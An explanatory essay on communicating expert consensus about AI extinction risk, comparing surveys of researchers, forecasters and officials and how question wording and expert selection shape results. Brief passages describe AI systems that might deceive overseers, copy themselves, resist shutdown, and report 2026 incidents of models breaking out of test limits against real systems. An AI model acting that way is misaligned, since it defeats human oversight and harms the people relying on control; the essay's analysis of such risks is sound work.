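# Communicating expert consensus and disagreement about AI extinction risk

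## What experts say about AI extinction, and why their agreement matters to audiences

Consensus communication means telling people what share of experts accept a claim. A sentence that does this is called a *consensus message*. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Experts openly disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and it is much less clear how to summarize their views honestly in one sentence.

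The climate figure comes from a review of 11,944 research abstracts, 4,014 of which took a position on the cause of recent warming. *Consensus on consensus* (2016), a synthesis by researchers who had run several of the earlier studies, put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%. The website Skeptical Science explains that agreement was higher in studies of people who knew more about climate science.

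No comparable figure exists for AI extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most researchers fall between the two, and their estimates vary widely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

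However, the 97% and 5% figures measure different things. The 97% is the share of climate scientists who agree with a claim about something already happening, while the 5% is the probability a typical AI researcher gives to something that has never happened. Climate scientists would presumably also give widely varying answers if asked for the probability that warming ends civilisation, and AI researchers agree far more about some other questions than about the probability of extinction from AI.

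### The claim and the case against it

*AI extinction risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. People could survive a permanent loss of control. Grace and colleagues put both outcomes into one question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an analysis of how fast AI development should go, models only the loss of control. Quoting a figure from either as "the chance that AI kills everyone" changes its meaning.

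*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* argues that the danger grows as AI systems improve, because a stronger system is more likely to end up with unintended aims and better able to escape human control, while safety research lags. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist shutdown, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People could also use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Most recently, fear has grown about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as an abstract, futuristic idea that today's systems have made plausible and that AI companies are starting to pursue.

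Sceptics dispute several parts of the argument. More than a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and about as many agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others think that sufficiently capable machines are too far away to worry about, or doubt that anyone will build them, as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, does in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some object to the priority given to extinction. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) is more concerned that some humans will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

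Field found that people who think of AI as a controllable tool tend to hold most of the sceptical views, while people who think of it as an uncontrollable agent tend to reject them. The first group also knew less of the research literature on AI safety, which Field takes as a sign that unfamiliarity contributes to scepticism. But the correlation fits the opposite explanation about as well, since people who find the danger credible have more reason to read about it. Even people who know the subject well disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, reports division over the risks of recursive improvement, its timing and whether it is possible at all.

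### Why agreement counts as evidence

A layperson would need a lot of time to settle the matter by following the arguments. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes such disputes as layered. At the bottom are the arguments that occur to anyone who first hears of the issue, then come the standard replies, then the replies to those. Gowers is a mathematician who claims no expertise in AI, and his own main objection had been that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts that among the bottom-layer arguments, which make people who have studied the question roll their eyes. He was unsettled partly because many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and he knew he had thought about the subject much less than he had thought about climate change.

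Treating other people's opinions as evidence in this way is reasonable, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that each expert answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that the experts make their mistakes independently. A layperson starts at even odds and then hears from ten of them. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. If nine say yes and one says no, the odds become 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 to 1 in favour. If five say yes and five say no, the odds are even again, and the layperson has learned something about how hard the question is but nothing about the answer.

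The calculation depends heavily on the experts being independent. Nine experts who trained under the same teacher, or who work for the same company, provide less evidence than nine independent ones. It also assumes that the experts are good at answering this kind of question, which is doubtful for AI extinction. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill, so their predictions are educated guesses and one piece of evidence among several. A climate scientist who attributes past warming to human activity has measurements to go on, while an AI researcher who gives a probability of extinction is predicting an event without precedent. Even perfect agreement among AI researchers should therefore persuade a listener less than agreement among climate scientists.

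Audiences respond to the agreement they think exists. *Perceived consensus* is the share of experts a person thinks agree, which may be far from the true share. According to the *gateway belief model*, correcting perceived consensus changes a person's own belief and worry, which in turn change their support for action. Psychologists have tested this model, particularly on climate change. They usually report the result as an *effect size*, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect size of about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

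### Headcount, probability and recommended action

Reports of expert opinion on AI extinction may describe how many experts hold a view, how probable they think extinction is, or what they think should be done. A headcount needs a stated *expert population*, the group whose opinions count, such as researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The 97% consensus figure on climate change is a headcount. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, gives a probability when he estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, recommends making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but gives no probability.

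Experts can agree much more on one question about AI extinction risk than on another. Suppose ten experts are asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century, and whether governments should spend more on AI safety research.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
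| Spend more on safety research? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the ten want more spending, but B's and J's estimates of the probability differ by a factor of eighty. A reporter could truthfully write that nine in ten experts want more safety research, that the *median respondent* (the person in the middle when the answers are ranked) puts the risk at 5%, or that the average estimate is 17.5%. The high estimates from I and J pull the average well above the median. The reporter could also truthfully write "Nine in ten experts say AI could cause human extinction", because nine gave an answer above zero. That is the worst of the four statements, since most readers would take it to mean that nine experts think extinction fairly likely.

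B and J can agree on spending because a precaution can be worth funding even when the disaster is unlikely. It is worth funding if it costs less than the probability of the disaster, times the fraction of that probability it removes, times the size of the loss. Because extinction is such a large loss and a research budget is modest, the threshold for spending may be well under 1%, and B's and J's estimates are both above it. Gowers relays a version of this reasoning, in which lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1%, if mathematicians could do it, would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

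Real researchers show the same pattern. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, even though their probability estimates varied widely. This agreement did not extend to more demanding actions. Asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, a little over a third of the same researchers chose slower, slightly more chose faster, and about a quarter chose the current speed. Opinion may have moved since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

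Agreement on the probability would not guarantee agreement on action either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. Two people who both estimate the risk at 5% could disagree about whether to accept it, depending on how much they value the growth.

Probability is also the easiest of the three to garble. It is informally called *p(doom)*, meaning a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and speakers often don't say which catastrophe or by when. Axios puts Hinton's figure beside a 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The missing date can matter even more, because the same belief about the danger gives different probabilities over different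 periods. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, over one year, and 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%, over ten years.

People also get dates wrong when they repeat forecasts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. Her main complaint is that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody can compute the rate from past cases, because there are none. Still, a listener learns more about how worried Hubinger is from "above 10%" than from "a serious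 risk". The problem is that people interpret the figure differently. Inside an AI company, as Axios observes, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outside it sounds like the failure rate of an aircraft.

### Who does the reporting

Researchers, campaigners, journalists and officials all pass on expert opinion about AI extinction, but for different purposes. Researchers mostly want to describe the field, which leaves them plenty of room to disagree. Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is widespread among AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not", citing a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 researchers.

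Campaigners want the public or the experts themselves to act. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The Center also wanted to change *second-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about what other people believe. It thought experts found it hard to voice their gravest concerns. This can lead to *pluralistic ignorance*, where many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that few others do. The Center hoped its statement would create *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways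 to control the pace of automated AI development.

Journalists have to describe a dispute accurately while it is still going on. One way to fail is *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported by experts or evidence when they are not. The usual remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*, which covers the dispute but also says where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. That is easy to say for human-caused warming, but for AI extinction it depends on whether the journalist means how many experts are on each side, how likely they think extinction is, or what they recommend doing about it.

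Officials need grounds for a decision, so they often find the recommended action most useful, though they may also cite experts to support a policy they already favour. Listeners know that speakers have motives, and they discount what they hear accordingly. For example, many people took Hubinger's warning for a blunder or for marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

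## Choosing which experts to count

Choosing experts on climate change is fairly easy, because people who publish on the climate know more about it than other scientists do. For AI extinction, no single profession studies everything a person would need to know to estimate the risk well: how fast AI systems will improve, whether people can keep control of them, how hard it would be for an uncontrolled system to kill everyone, and how governments and companies would react.

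Suppose an expert sees an 80% chance that AI much more capable than people arrives this century, a 20% chance that people then permanently lose control of it, and a 25% chance that this loss of control kills everyone. Multiplying the three gives a 4% chance of extinction. If the expert raises the last two figures to 50% each, the result is 20%. A machine learning researcher may have a well-founded opinion about the first figure but little basis for the third, while an official who works on biological weapons may be in the opposite position. Each one's overall estimate would depend heavily on questions outside their field.

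### What the candidates know

Authors at AI conferences are a common choice, partly because their names are easy to collect. They know how AI systems work and where they fail, but many have never studied how one might escape control. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. One question was about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

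A vocabulary test probably understates what these researchers know. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. That is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, so some of them must have met the idea under another name or worked it out themselves. Still, Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, has a point that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

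AI safety researchers know the arguments and the relevant experiments best, and they are much more worried than other experts. Field asked respondents how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety group had only about ten members, most from the fellowship that funded the survey. The bigger problem is that people often go into safety research because they are already worried. Their worry may be well founded, just as someone who became an epidemiologist out of fear of pandemics may be right about pandemics. But a survey taken after they entered the field cannot measure how much of their worry came from what they learned there.

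Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a very similar question. The audience was not an expert group, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

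Staff of the leading AI companies see unreleased systems and know how quickly their own work is speeding up. They often hold shares in their employers too, and it is hard to say which way this biases them. Talk of danger could lower the value of the shares by bringing regulation, or raise it by persuading investors that the technology is immensely powerful. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews in which company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they had watched confident objections fail year after year, and academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI.

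Social pressure also differs between companies and academia. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, whereas a PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. It is therefore risky to treat either group as neutral. The study is better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold them, because only seven of the 25 interviewees worked at leading AI companies at the time, nine were academics, and Field and colleagues found ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

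*Superforecasters* are people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They are practised at estimating probabilities and at checking how often similar things have happened before. But they earned their records on questions that were settled fairly soon, and most are not AI specialists. A habit of expecting little change makes forecasts more accurate in most years but less accurate when something new happens.

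Security officials know about weapons, adversaries and how quickly governments respond. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Asked for their top three AI threats to national security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI, roughly as expected from people whose job is to watch adversaries. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and 85% of respondents already worked on AI risks or opportunities, so the sample represents security practitioners interested in AI better than it represents the security establishment. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

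Scholars of ethics and society know how institutions fail and who gets hurt when they do. Many of them study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, which compete with extinction for attention and funding, so they have some incentive to play extinction down. Surveys about extinction rarely include many of these scholars. A broader group of 272 experts took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. According to MIT Sloan (2026), they came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries. The experts compared 24 categories of AI risk and placed AI with dangerous capabilities among the five most likely sources of the most severe harm. The study ranks this danger against other AI risks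 but does not give a probability of extinction.

### How the answer changes with the group

The best way to compare groups of experts is to give them all the same questionnaire at the same time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one such survey, of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Most later researchers have chosen their own question and their own group. The table shows the main recent results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran both the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the expert panel.

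| Who answered | When | How many | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and existential risk leaders at a summit | February 2026 | 59 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences | October 2023 | 1,321 | AI progress leading to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (no date) | 5% |
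| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 88 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 30 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 88 | The same | 2.13% |
| Experts on the institute's panel | May–June 2026 | 277 in a 2025 round | An AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
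| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Up to 111 | AI-driven extinction within 50 years | Below 1% |
| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Up to 111 | AI operating outside human control within ten years | 33% |

Safety leaders and superforecasters answered different questions, so the roughly 65-fold gap between their figures in the last column does not measure how much they disagree about extinction. The summit question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it did not mention AI, so the safety leaders' 25% covers every cause, not only AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. The fairest comparison in the table is between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question in the same year. The AI experts' median was about eight times the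 superforecasters'.

The safety leaders' survey was also unusually selective about whose answers it included among its 59. The organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and counted only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated memos by prominent people who held those ideas. An organiser replied, surely correctly, that many attendees had thought about the questions long before. Estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%, so selecting people who were concerned about the risk did not produce agreement.

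The panel, which the institute surveys monthly (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), is a very different mix of people from the tournament's 29 specialists. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. A reporter who calls both groups "AI experts" is using the same term for two different populations.

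The panel's superforecasters were more worried than its experts about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters think serious harm from AI is likely, but at least in the tournament, they were more doubtful than the specialists that it would reach the most extreme levels.

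The choice of outcome can affect a survey's results more than the choice of experts. The security practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI would escape human control, but most of them put extinction below 1%. They also disagreed widely about control, with the middle half of their answers running from 15% to 75%. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the press office of the Institute for Security and Technology, misstated the 33% median as a share of respondents when it announced that "33% expected" AI to escape control within ten years.

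### Why eight weeks of argument changed little

The gap between specialists and superforecasters might exist only because neither side had heard the other's case. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all specialists. Neither group was a random sample. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants.

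The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left a large population and a working economy would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused these changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of the language model GPT-4.

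Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Field's suggestion that scepticism comes largely from not knowing the safety literature also looks weaker here, because these sceptics studied the subject for about two working weeks and their risk estimates stayed near one in a thousand. Unfamiliarity may still explain some scepticism among conference authors, but people who have studied the subject can be sceptical too.

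The participants did not disagree mainly about the next few years either. They looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Their forecasts date from 2023. Some sceptics may have revised their estimates since July and August 2026, when several incidents came to light in which leading AI models broke out of their test limits and acted against real systems.

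Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. The groups disagreed about how soon AI will far exceed people in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The institute also asked how likely either extinction or a large fall in population or well-being was within the next thousand years. The median answer was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. So the sceptics also saw a substantial chance of serious harm, but they thought it would come later or stop short of extinction.

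### Whether anyone is an expert on this

One could accept all these results and still conclude that none of the groups should count as experts. People usually become expert at prediction by making many judgements and finding out which were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has ever found out whether a forecast of human extinction was right, so on this argument conference authors, superforecasters and safety researchers are all amateurs at forecasting it.

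The tournament provides some evidence for this view. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

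The specialists did better on AI specifically. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason, though not a very strong one, to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Specialists also expected much faster progress than superforecasters did in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters were closer, although both groups were far too optimistic. Specialists may just tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, and AI happened to change rapidly.

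One reply is that the alternatives are worse. Educated members of the public who answered the tournament's short-term questions did about as well as the bottom 3% of its participants. Another reply is that people have expertise on parts of the question, such as whether current systems resist shutdown or how quickly AI is taking over AI research, even if nobody has expertise on the whole. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, accepts that both groups might be wrong and treats their forecasts as a starting point.

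The reply is the stronger position as long as the claim stays modest. A lack of proven experts is a good reason not to present any group's median as a measurement of the risk. But it doesn't support the belief that the risk is small, because that belief is also a forecast made without a track record.

### Why similar opinions count for less

Surveying more people does not solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* experts gives an estimate equal to the truth plus an error. Each error has variance σ², a measure of how far estimates typically miss, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then

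σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the experts' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the average is σ²/n, so the average keeps improving as more experts answer. If ρ is 0.2, 100 experts provide only as much information as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8, independent ones. A thousand experts are equivalent to about 4.98, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1/0.2, or 5.

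*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives an extreme example. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question that the conference authors had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. Counting each model as a separate expert would make the question look nearly settled, even though the models learned from much the same human writing, including published surveys of experts. Indeed, 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

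Human experts also read one another's work. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' final median was 3%, though the similarity could be a coincidence. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute thought how the question was asked had affected the experts less than it affected the public, because most experts already had considered views. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants generally said their own colleagues saw the risks much as they did.

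Experts' views can be correlated without anyone copying. Climate scientists agree partly because they have all seen the same temperature records, and their agreement is persuasive because those records are good. A listener should ask what the experts have in common. Agreement based on strong evidence is a convenient summary of that evidence, but if what the experts share is a reading list, an employer or a social circle, asking many of them adds little to asking a few.

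Combining opinions still reduces the errors that people do not share. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. However, a median cannot remove an error that the whole group makes. With ρ at 0.2, adding a second hundred experts from the same group raises the effective number from 4.8 to 4.9. Adding a hundred from a group whose errors are unrelated to the first group's raises it to 9.6. Real groups' errors are never completely unrelated, but asking a different kind of expert usually helps more than asking more of the same kind.

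### Reporting the choice

Anyone reporting expert opinion on AI extinction should name the population precisely enough that readers can tell who was eligible. "Experts" is too vague, and so is "AI safety leaders" without the explanation that they had attended a summit on existential risk. The same sentence should also give the number who answered and the date, if they fit.

The reporter should then say why they chose this group. One reason to choose conference authors is that they know how the systems work, and one reason to choose superforecasters is their record of accurate forecasts. It helps to settle on the group before looking at its answer, because a campaigner who picks the summit for its answer of 25%, or a sceptic who picks the superforecasters for theirs of 0.38%, can always find a respectable reason afterwards.

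A second population should appear beside the first, preferably one that answered the same question and is likely to err for different reasons. The reporter should give both figures and not average them, since the average of 3% and 0.38% is an estimate that neither group holds. For example:

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 29 AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 participants chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests gave 0.4%. The specialists know the technology better, and the forecasters have more practice at judging probabilities. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT.

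## Reading and summarising the surveys

Two surveys of similar people can produce results that sound contradictory. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for the research organisation AI Impacts, and between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Eight months later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worried them most, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the UCL figure as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. But both results can be right, because the first team asked how likely such an outcome was and the UCL team asked about researchers' main worries.

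### What each team asked

AI Impacts asked closed questions that respondents answered with a probability. UCL asked an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and will almost certainly flood politics with fake videos. That researcher could truthfully name fake videos as the biggest worry, and would count towards the 38–51% in the AI Impacts survey but not towards the 3.4% in the UCL survey.

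Other worries also look much smaller in answers to the open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those asked said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 8.8% of the UCL answers named misinformation, but that doesn't mean AI researchers are relaxed about it. Within the UCL survey, cybercrime was among the top three harms when respondents chose from a list, yet only 0.9% of the open answers were about fraud and 1.2% about security. Because the open answers were spread across about 50 categories, even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%, and existential risk came 16th.

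The two groups gave similar answers where the questions overlapped. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones from *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So a researcher can be optimistic about AI overall without thinking the chance of the worst case is negligible.

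The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and could put an answer in up to three. "Existential risk" was separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). In the AI Impacts questions, permanent disempowerment counts the same as extinction, so a fair comparison would include at least some of these answers. The four categories add up to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one, so combining them could roughly triple the 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, combines related categories in this way when describing how people use AI, and reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

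Anyone who sincerely believes that AI has even a 10% chance of ending humanity has good reason to worry about that more than about fake videos, so the gap between the two surveys needs explaining. Some respondents may see extinction as too distant to worry about now. Others may have come up with a probability only because they were asked for one. The second explanation probably accounts for a good deal of the gap, because only 10.3% of the AI Impacts respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The AI Impacts figures are therefore better evidence of whether researchers dismiss the risk when they consider it, and the UCL figure is better evidence of how often it is the first thing they think of.

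### Where the 38% and 51% come from

The range covers four questions. Everyone who took the AI Impacts survey was supposed to get the general question in the table, plus one of the other three, assigned at random.

| Question | Number who answered | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
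| Plain: future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year: the same as the plain question, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The three groups add up to 2,637 of the 2,778 people surveyed, or 95%, so the figure of 655 answers does not mean that most people refused to answer. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

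Because AI Impacts assigned the last three questions at random, differences between their results should come from the wording or from chance. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate is twice as high. But the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so when nearly half already give 10% or more, a small shift is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

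The paper by Grace and colleagues sometimes describes these shares as people who gave "at least" 10% and once as people who gave "greater than" 10%. The difference matters because so many people answer exactly 10%. For the loss-of-control question, "at least" must be right because the median answer was 10%. If 51% had given more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

It is harder to explain why the general question produced the lowest share. The question covers every extremely bad outcome, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, both of which should raise the probability. The most likely reason is the format, which required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and probably made them think harder about the alternatives.

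The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The general question came early and the extinction questions came at the end. By then all respondents had seen extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so we can't tell from the results how they would have answered without that reminder. But half of the respondents had rated risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a set of replies to the survey's critics.

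### Who answered, and who did not

AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. UCL wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers in an online archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while Grace gives it as 4%. The higher figure is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one on the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. The fairest comparison is the share of everyone contacted who finished the survey, which was 5.3% for UCL and 13.2% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, while UCL offered no payment.

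Still, only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded. On the plain question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone contacted would be about 7% if all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, and about 92% if they all would have given at least 10%. Because the response rate alone leaves such a wide range, the important question is whether worried researchers were more likely to answer.

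Suppose that worried researchers, those who give extinction at least a 10% chance, were twice as likely to respond as the others. If 31 of every 100 researchers were worried, and 20% of them responded compared with 10% of the other 69, the survey would have about six worried respondents and seven others. The worried share of respondents would be 47%. A twofold bias would therefore mean that the true share was 31%, much lower than 47% but still a large minority.

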